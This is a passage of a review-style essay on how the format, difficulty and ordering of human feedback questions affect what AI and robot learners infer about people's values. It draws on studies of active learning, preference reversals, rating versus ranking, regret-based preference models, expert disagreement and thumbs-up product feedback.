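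The last pairing also shows that learning can improve without any change in the teacher's experience. Merker and colleagues asked people to compare ways for a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, after earlier demonstrations had taught it some parts of the task badly. Telling people which part had been taught badly, such as the distance to keep from a person, reduced their workload and improved what the robot learned. Separately, making the robot discard its unreliable conclusions about that part before it chose its questions also improved learning significantly, but workload stayed the same (p = 0.985).

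Nobody appears to have tested demonstrations, corrections, marking the best part, descriptions or written rules against comparisons by having the same people rate the workload of both formats and then training a model on each set of answers. Comparisons with extra questions are a partial exception. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a mushroom-picking game in which people also said which features they preferred, and the researchers set out to measure both the learning and the added effort. Koppol's experiment would be a good starting point for such a study of the other formats, since it already has four formats and two tasks and only needs a model trained on the feedback.

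## Can a question be both easy to answer and informative?

A developer who uses comparisons can still choose which pairs to show. If one chatbot answer is helpful and the other is gibberish, choosing takes no effort, but everyone makes the same choice, so the learner gains no information about what this teacher values. If the two answers are nearly identical, choosing is hard and the learner still gains no information. In active learning, where the learner selects its own questions, researchers use a formula to find better pairs between these extremes.

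### How much an answer reveals

Suppose a learner assigns a 50% probability to a teacher caring more about accuracy than warmth, and 50% to the reverse. It shows the teacher answer A, which is correct but blunt, and answer B, which is friendly but contains a small mistake. A teacher who cares more about accuracy would pick A 90% of the time, and one who cares more about warmth would pick A 10% of the time.

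Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. If the teacher picks A with probability p, the uncertainty about the answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The information in a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the teacher's values:

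information = H(average p) − average H(p)

In the example, the learner expects A half the time, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it knew which kind of teacher it had, it could predict the answer with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits. The answer therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the teacher on average. The table compares this question with two less clear ones.

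| Chance of picking A: accuracy / warmth | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if values were known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The subtraction penalises questions that the teacher can't answer reliably. The learner is equally unsure of the answer in every row, but in the last row the teacher is only guessing, so the answer reveals nothing about values. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) presents this calculation as a search for the questions on which the learner's hypotheses disagree most.

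### A rule that could choose identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this formula to replace a popular rule called volume removal, which tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible with each answer. For two options, the older rule amounts to maximising this score:

score = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the learner assigns to each answer, averaged over its hypotheses. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever both probabilities are 0.5. All three questions in the table score 0.5, and so does a question with two identical options. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the software rarely found the highest-scoring question and selected a more useful one instead.

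They give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres a second. A question that divides the range in half would have the teacher choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

To test the formula on people, the researchers recruited 15 participants for simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule each question came from. They found the information formula's questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, participants were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart with these questions.

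After the driving and tossing tasks, people saw the behaviour the robot had learned under each rule and preferred what it had learned under the information formula (p < 0.05). They judged by their own preferences, so this is some evidence that the formula captured those preferences more faithfully, as well as making the questions easier to answer. But each participant had ranked the relevant features in plain language beforehand, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual.

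Volume removal was also a weak baseline, since it sometimes produced pairs that people couldn't tell apart. In simulations, the formula led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, and the study with people didn't include random questions. These results show that the formula avoids pairs people can't tell apart, but they give less reason to think its questions are easier than random ones.

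### Counting the teacher's time

The formula gives the information per question, but a developer usually pays for the teacher's time. Suppose the teacher needs 30 seconds to read both answers in full and then chooses with the 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities. Showing only the opening lines cuts this to 5 seconds but makes the choice less reliable, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Two full comparisons a minute yield about 1.1 bits, while twelve quick ones initially yield about 1.4 bits.

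The quick questions soon lose their advantage because the learner has only one bit to find out, and each answer leaves less for the next. If the answers are independent, both methods supply about 0.74 bits in the first minute. A learner that then chooses the more likely hypothesis would be right 92% of the time with quick questions and 90% with full readings. However, the teacher would have made twelve decisions with quick questions and only two with full readings.

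*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reasoning to different kinds of question. The learner had to find out which words have positive or negative connotations. People could label one word, pick the most positive or negative of four and label it, or rank all four and mark where the positive ones end. The researchers timed real people answering each kind of question, then used simulated annotators to count how many questions the learner needed to reach 75% accuracy. The total time is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

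| Question | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | about 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 6.5 | 468 | about 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | about 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. When the learner chose questions by information per second, it needed over 57% less time than with labels alone. The simulated annotators never got tired or careless, so these savings depend on people ranking their 191st set of words as carefully as their first.

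### Easy questions that never settle the matter

Unreliable answers can still be informative if there are enough of them. If the teacher picks A 70% of the time under one hypothesis and 30% under the other, enough answers will show which hypothesis is right. But more answers won't help if both hypotheses predict the same ones.

Suppose answer A is now correct and friendly, while B is wrong and rude. A teacher who cares more about accuracy picks A 95% of the time, and so does one who cares more about warmth. The learner's uncertainty about the choice is 0.29 bits, and it would still be 0.29 bits if the learner knew the teacher's values, so the choice gives the learner no information about those values. Even after a thousand answers, the learner still thinks the two kinds of teacher equally likely.

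Those thousand answers could look like excellent data, because the teacher would give them quickly, confidently and consistently, and other teachers would agree. But a developer who chose questions because they were pleasant to answer might never discover that the learner doesn't know what to do when accuracy and warmth conflict. To find this out, the developer has to ask the teacher questions where the two conflict, even if choosing between them is uncomfortable.

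Something similar happened in simulations by Merker and colleagues, where explanations told people which feature of a robot's behaviour to focus on. The researchers assumed that anyone given an explanation would ignore every other feature. When earlier teaching had gone wrong on just one feature, robots taught this way learned quickly at first and then got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

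In the user study, explanations made the questions easier, but people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant "liked balancing" the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted one. Explanations still improved learning, but the study stopped after ten questions per task, which may have been too early for the later decline to appear. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot resolves its uncertainty.

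Response times could make some easy questions more useful. People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes a method that uses this to estimate how much someone prefers an option. In simulations on three real datasets, adding response times made learning considerably faster, and the times were most informative on questions where people had strong preferences. If two hypotheses predict the same choice but different strengths of preference, response times could distinguish between them, as long as the teacher is still reading carefully.

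### Finding better pairs to show

The formula can only select from the pairs a learner can generate. A delivery robot can't learn whether someone would accept a longer route to avoid asphalt if every available route has the same surface. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the simulated surroundings as well as the routes.

CRED first samples several sets of values that the teacher might hold. It works out the best route for each set, then uses the information formula to choose the most informative pair of routes. It repeats this with different road surfaces and keeps the surfaces that produce the best question.

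The researchers compared CRED with two other methods in a study of 25 people. One method used CRED's formula to choose from random movements in random surroundings. The other generated movements from the robot's current estimate of the person's values, with some random variation. For each method, people answered six comparisons in each of two tasks, carrying coffee over a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and a reward they had set, where 1 is a perfect match.

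| Median result | CRED | Random movements | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's questions were both the easiest and the most informative. Its advantages were statistically significant, except for its higher accuracy than random movements in the table task. But of the other two methods, the robot learned less from the one with easier questions.

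Random movements were competitive with CRED on the delivery task in simulation, but their accuracy fell well behind when real people gave the feedback. Tung and colleagues found that people had trouble interpreting these movements, which didn't have to reach the destination. The simulated teachers could calculate the value of any route, however strange it looked. The formula can therefore overrate a question if its model of the teacher leaves out how hard the options are to understand.

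The study doesn't show how well CRED captures people's own values, because the researchers told participants what to prefer. For deliveries, they told participants to avoid asphalt and said that crossing grass might waste energy. The researchers' reward also gave exact weights to distance and each surface. A participant who followed the instructions but worried less about grass would have lowered the accuracy score without making a mistake.

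### The order of the questions

A question's difficulty can depend on what came before it. An annotator who judges five answers about tax law in a row has to learn the subject only once. If the learner alternates between tax law, poetry and first aid, each pair of answers may be just as informative in theory but take more effort to judge.

*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) compared ways of choosing a robot's questions, with 26 people teaching a small humanoid robot called NAO. One strategy asked about whatever the robot was most uncertain about, which is the usual approach in active learning. Another tried to reduce the teacher's workload by considering the flow of the questions, and a hybrid combined the two. The paper describes the hybrid as a good compromise between the robot's learning and the teacher's workload, which implies that the robot learned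 somewhat less when its questions spared the teacher as much as possible.

Effort can also affect the quality of the answers. *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), Racca's doctoral dissertation, reports that the choice of strategy affected teachers' error rates and response times as well as their workload. A learner that ignores the order of its questions may therefore choose a question that looks more informative but get a less reliable answer. The hybrid is a sensible default when switching subjects is tiring, but the best balance probably depends on the task.

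### Agreement is a poor guide to learning

The pairs that people agree on are probably the easiest to judge. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether it is safe to keep these pairs when teaching a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the human label. A synthetic labeller always chose the clip with the higher score under a formula written for the task.

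In the first round, people and the synthetic labeller judged the same clips for all three tasks. The researchers then trained robots on each set of labels, using 100 pairs at a time. In the table, a score of 1 means the robot performed as well as one trained directly on the task's formula.

| Task | Human and synthetic labels that matched | Score, synthetic labels | Score, human labels on random pairs | Score, human labels on the pairs with most agreement |
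|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Run | 58% | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

Human and synthetic labels matched least often for running, yet both produced similar robots. They matched most often for walking, where the robots differed most. One reason may be that a match rate counts every pair equally, although some pairs matter much more to the learner than others. People could also call a pair a tie, which the synthetic labeller never did in this round. The researchers suggest that these ties helped the robots learn.

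For standing and walking, choosing the pairs people agreed on most did worse than choosing pairs at random. For running, it made little difference. Choosing the pairs people agreed on least did worst in all three tasks. This is roughly what the information formula would predict. Answers about contested pairs involve a lot of guesswork, and a set of only obvious pairs may leave out the closer cases the learner needs.

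Agreement was also misleading over the full ten rounds. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. But after the last round, the robots trained on human labels had fallen behind those trained on synthetic labels, averaging 0.61 against 0.96 for standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to choose once the robot's behaviour was close to the target, but that is hard to reconcile with the rise in agreement. People may instead have agreed on a standard that differed from the formula used to generate the synthetic labels. That formula also produced the final scores, which gave the synthetic labels an advantage.

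### What the formula leaves out

The information formula is applied to one question at a time and assumes that answering it doesn't change the teacher. If comparisons between accuracy and warmth remain the most informative, the learner will keep asking for them, however bored the teacher becomes. An annoyed teacher may also quit, and the formula doesn't account for the lost answers.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a partial remedy: subtract a penalty from each question's information. The learner asks the question with the highest remaining value and stops when every question's penalty exceeds its information. The penalty could reflect the time a question takes or how many similar ones the teacher has already seen. But the developer has to express it in bits, and no workload questionnaire provides a way to convert an extra minute of boredom into bits. In their simulations, they used a penalty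 that was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature, so they didn't test whether the method could manage boredom.

A change in reliability is easier to express in the formula. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about which of two answers is better, and each puts the gap at one point. Asking the careful teacher in the Bradley-Terry example, who picks the better answer 95% of the time, yields about 0.72 bits of information. If that teacher becomes as unreliable as the careless one, who picks it 62% of the time, the same question yields only 0.04 bits. A learner that still treats the teacher's answers as 95% reliable will become far too confident. It can't assume a steady decline either, because practice can make people more reliable.

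Some learners estimate both the teacher's values and the teacher's reliability, as do several versions of the algorithm in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026). A learner that kept updating its reliability estimate during the session could switch to pairs with a larger gap when reliability fell. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the careless teacher would also be right 95% of the time if the gap were six points instead of one.

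## Do different ways of asking reveal different values?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that two ways of asking sometimes point to different values. The information formula treats a teacher's values as fixed, with each answer helping to uncover them, under which such differences could only be errors.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

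| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

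Random error can't easily explain this. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the time, and did the reverse only 3.1% of the time. Suppose each student had a single preference in each pair, and that choices and prices were separate, imperfect reports of it. Choices were split almost evenly, while students priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. A single set of preferences could come close to both results only if the choices were nearly random. Yet students described their preferences as fairly strong, and just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices. In a smaller experiment, 14 men made every choice and named every price three times, then played for real money. Choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher was still almost seven times as common as the reverse.

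One explanation is anchoring. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else. If they don't adjust far enough, a bet with a $16 prize is overpriced by more than one with a $4 prize. The students priced long shots $3.56 above their average result and safe bets 7 cents below theirs. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

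The other explanation is compatibility: people give extra weight to whatever is expressed in the same terms as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar amounts count for more than the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, favoured this account after finding the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. A researcher could counter anchoring by changing the number people start from, but countering compatibility would mean asking for a different kind of answer.

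### Stable values or values formed by the question

Many statistical models assume that people have stable values and that each feedback format measures them with some error. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), for example, every item has one underlying value that generates both thumbs-up ratings and comparisons, and the formats differ only in accuracy and cost. In such models, fidelity means closeness to the underlying value, and a developer can improve it by using a more accurate format or combining several.

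The alternative is that people often form a judgment when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. It differs from a "non-attitude", which is an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where someone had rated an identical chatbot reply more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?", perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers picked only inconsistent ratings, these percentages don't show how common constructed preferences are in feedback generally. They also relied heavily on content to sort the cases, assuming, for instance, that nobody has real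 preferences about a routine greeting.

A rewording test gives a better idea of how stable people's answers are. People rated the harmfulness of pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. Their two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The test used only three pairs, but it suggests that many judgments stay about the same when a prompt is reworded, though a substantial minority don't.

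If people construct a preference when they are asked about it, a learner has no existing value to estimate. A faithful learner has to match the judgment the teacher would stand by after considering what each way of asking brings out. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of reasonable versions of the question has a weak preference for A, and the learner should record it as weak. If no judgment holds up, the learner should remain uncertain. A developer who used only one format would not find out that the answers depend on the format, because the teacher might answer consistently within it.

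### Ratings and rankings of the same AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar conflicts in feedback on a language model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared the same answers in pairs. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons on 500 pairs.

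| Verdicts from ratings and rankings | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats give different results about 60% of the time, mostly because one produces a tie and the other a winner. These ties are easy to explain without any change in values, since a person might give two good answers a 6 each and still see a difference when they are side by side. Opposite winners are more worrying. Both formats produced a winner in about 41% of pairs, and in a third of those the winners were different.

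Even this may not be due to format, because the raters and the rankers may have been different people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's rankings matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying the same rule to the table gives about 63%, so switching formats caused no more disagreement than switching people.

The conflicts also lack the clear direction that made the betting results so convincing. According to the paper's summary, raters favoured denser answers and rankers favoured accuracy. But in an example from the interviews, the rankers liked an answer for its density and the raters marked it down for the same reason. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need the same people to use both formats and to repeat some items within each.

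The format did affect which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, one on ratings and one on rankings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. People compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows the gain in win rate over Alpaca's ordinary answers, in percentage points.

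| Reward model | People judged by ranking | People judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rankings | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

A developer who asked people to rank would have strongly favoured the first reward model, and one who asked them to rate would have seen almost no difference. These models were weak by current standards, but judging a method with its own feedback format is a problem for stronger models too.

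The later paper *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a possible mechanism in AI judges, where comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. This is plausible for people too, since when two answers have the same content, there is little besides tone and style to compare.

Changing the task can also change how much people agree. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators first picked the best of five summaries and later ranked as many as they wanted. Their average agreement (kappa) on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But they had used the old interface for six months and were new to the second. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so inexperience probably caused part of the drop.

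### What a comparison expresses

Even within one feedback format, a learner can misread what the teacher means. When a person compares two clips of a robot, most algorithms assume the person prefers the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people look more at the quality of the robot's decisions.

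One clip shows a car speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would prefer the second. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues measure decision quality by regret, the amount a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones:

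regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Each term is the negative of the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used. The asterisks mean that V and Q are now calculated for the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's current behaviour.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so an algorithm that adds up rewards predicts that people will choose between them at random. But each step away loses a point and adds a step to the remaining route, which loses another. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. With b at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula turns that difference into a 98% chance of preferring the first clip.

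The researchers taught 50 crowd workers the dollar value of everything in such a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, and the total-reward model about 54%, so even the regret model left much of what people did unexplained.

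The misreading matters because more comparisons can't always correct it. If the van gained one point per step instead of losing one, the totals of any two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount. The predicted choices wouldn't change, but the van would now do best by never arriving. With small sets of human comparisons, the regret model produced a nearly perfect van more often than the total-reward model. With large sets, both models produced one, although Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, its van did worse than one moving at random.

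*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when algorithms keep misreading comparisons this way. The distinction mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training, because the teacher judges one complete answer. It would matter more for an AI agent whose teacher sees only part of a long task.

### Training teachers to fit the algorithm

A developer can respond to such a mismatch by changing the algorithm or by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the rewards in the delivery game, then tried to get them to base their comparisons on either total reward or regret.

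| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices clearly moved towards | Learned reward improved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's total reward or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Both | Both |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Both | Regret only |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Total reward only | Both |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Total reward only | Both |

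The last and simplest method was to change the wording of the question. Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects on people's choices were small, and only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. People who saw the neutral question already leaned towards regret, which left less room to move them further that way.

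Training to use regret had no clear effect on choices in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired participants, who reported more trouble focusing than those who learned to add up rewards. But the learned reward improved, which is odd if the choices hadn't changed. Both results are uncertain because each group had ten people and the researchers judged improvements by eye from graphs.

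Such training can recover a teacher's values or replace them, depending on what it changes. In this experiment, the researchers gave people the values to teach, so the training could only change how people expressed them, like teaching someone which end of a rating scale means "good". The researchers could also check whether the learner recovered those values, and in most cases it did so more often after the training.

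Real annotators have no such answer key. Suppose a developer tells annotators to judge medical advice by its immediate outcome, and they start approving reckless advice that happened to work. This does no harm if the learner treats their approvals as judgments of outcomes alone. But if it treats them as everything the annotators care about, it will miss their objection to recklessness, which the developer's instructions removed from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions. The first would teach a learner that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

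Teachers may also adapt without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who thought their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted. Such answers may be closer to the developer's purpose than answers based on personal taste.

### Letting a language model interview the teacher

Interviews give people a chance to explain what they want without having to think of everything themselves. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Other groups wrote a paragraph describing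 their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants.

Participants spent up to five minutes giving GPT-4 information and then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Methods also did better on the main measure if they raised this score quickly. Participants then rated how mentally demanding the process had been, on a seven-point question based on the NASA-TLX.

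Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm the difference for moral questions. People also generally found the yes-or-no questions less demanding. This is the clearest case so far of an easier method also capturing people's values more faithfully, because participants judged the test cases by their own values rather than by a target the researchers had taught them. For articles, open questions also led to significantly better predictions than labelling examples.

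The written paragraphs' failures help explain the result. GPT-4 predicted people's judgments of email addresses slightly less accurately when it had their paragraphs than when it had no information about them. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer could have asked about exceptions like this one.

An interviewer could also give people ideas they didn't already have. Li and colleagues compared people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a paragraph, and found that similar proportions of both groups answered yes to each test case. This suggests that the questioning didn't shift answers overall, but individual changes may have cancelled out. Both groups also answered the test cases immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they would give the same answers a week later.

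The doubt is greater for the preferences that emerged in Kim and colleagues' study, which didn't test predictions on new decisions at all.

### Disagreement on principle

When people disagree with each other, the usual approach is to fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that this treats differences between people as noise around a shared ranking.

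Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found differences between experts that don't look like noise. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales. They had discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand. Even so, their agreement on a standard measure ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

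Raters agreed least on whether an answer was clear about the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 on this scale, including 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. A developer screening for careless workers might have removed the first psychiatrist for giving the same score so often.

The interviews suggest instead that the psychiatrists judged answers by different standards. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because the AI couldn't know how isolated the user was or what help they could get. The lenient one thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Averaging a 2 from the first with a 4 from the second gives a 3, which neither would defend. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether an answer would encourage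 someone to seek help.

Some of the disagreement could still come from the instructions. A rubric that stated whether a disclaimer was compulsory might have brought the scores closer together, although the psychiatrists could then have disagreed about the rubric. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have made their decisions sound more principled than they were. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score on the harm scales means more harm or less, which makes it hard to tell how the strict psychiatrist's scores relate to each other.

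The experts differed more over answers about suicide than over those about attention-deficit disorder, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. They differed slightly more over answers that might reinforce hallucinations than over those about suicide. If developers discard contested items to clean up their data, they may discard the ones where safety matters most. For disclaimers, they would do better to ask the experts directly, decide on a rule and record who disagreed. Collecting more scores from the same three people would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

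### Comparing tests of fidelity

Researchers have four main ways of checking whether a learner has captured a teacher's values, and each can miss something different.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known target | Teach people a set of values and see whether the learner recovers it | Whether the method would capture values of their own |
| Held-out choices | Predict the teacher's decisions on new cases | Distortions that affect the training and test questions alike |
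| Repeated questions | Ask again later or in different words | Consistent answers to the wrong question |
| Endorsement | Show the teacher what follows from their answers and ask if they accept it | Politeness, pressure, or the lack of a settled view |

Knox and Hatgis-Kessell used a known target because it gives the clearest measurement. A known target suits questions about how people express their values, but it assumes that they don't form those values as they answer.

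Held-out choices test a learner against people's own values. But if the training data and the test both consist of comparisons, a learner that has learned to favor stylish answers will pass. Bansal's results show how much the test format can matter, so a developer should also test on held-out decisions in a format the learner wasn't trained on.

Repeating questions is easy and catches people who have no view, but it would not have caught the preference reversals. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded after one of their experiments, a student had chosen the same safe bet over a long shot three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He was fairly consistent within each format, yet he put a higher price on the bet he had rejected.

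Endorsement comes closest to what a teacher values on reflection, but the same student shows how it can fail. Lichtenstein explained to him what his answers implied. He would pay 550 points for the long shot, trade it for the safe bet, which he preferred to play, and then sell the safe bet for 401 points. This would leave him with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and he could repeat the same trades. He saw the problem immediately, but he wouldn't lower his price for the long shot "just to make myself look rational", and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

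Teachers may also endorse things out of courtesy. All six of Gooding's annotators told their employer that a new tool for highlighting words was useful, including one who had never used it. A blind choice between two trained models avoids some of this, because the teacher doesn't know which one the developer prefers.

When someone's answers still conflict after they have seen the consequences, more careful measurement won't produce a single value. The developer can at least ask in a way that resembles the decision the system will make. A system that picks bets for the student to play should learn from his choices, and one that sells bets for him should learn from the prices he sets. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so rating one answer may be closer to their experience than comparing two.

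## What happens when product users can give feedback with one click?

A chatbot user who presses thumbs up has already read the answer for their own purposes, so giving feedback takes about a second, and it is hard to imagine a format that takes less effort from a teacher. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users may also be better placed than hired annotators to judge answers to their own questions. But the developer learns very little from each click, and only hears from people who choose to click.

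### What a click can record

A thumbs up or thumbs down conveys at most one bit of information. If someone asks for a recipe and presses thumbs down, the dish may have been too spicy, the answer too long or the app too slow. ChatGPT users also couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, according to *Constraining Participation* (2024), so someone who pressed thumbs up before tasting the dish couldn't switch to thumbs down if it tasted bad.

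A missing click is even harder to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although only about 0.1% of messages receive one. A model trained this way learns what attracts hearts, which may be quite different from what makes an answer good.

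### Who clicks

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns. People respond far more often when feedback is an expected part of the work. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) asked participants for feedback after each completed analysis.

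| System | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Messages with a heart | About 0.1% |
| Google's coding assistant | Turns with a thumb | 0.6% |
| Google's coding assistant | Conversations with at least one thumb | 2% |
| Genomics assistant, feedback requested | Feedback submissions per conversation | 86.5% |

Few users click, and their reactions to the answer influence whether they do, so the feedback is biased as well as noisy. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and satisfies the user with 8,000 of them. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click, the developer receives 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of the answers were satisfactory. More traffic would produce more clicks but leave the 44% unchanged.

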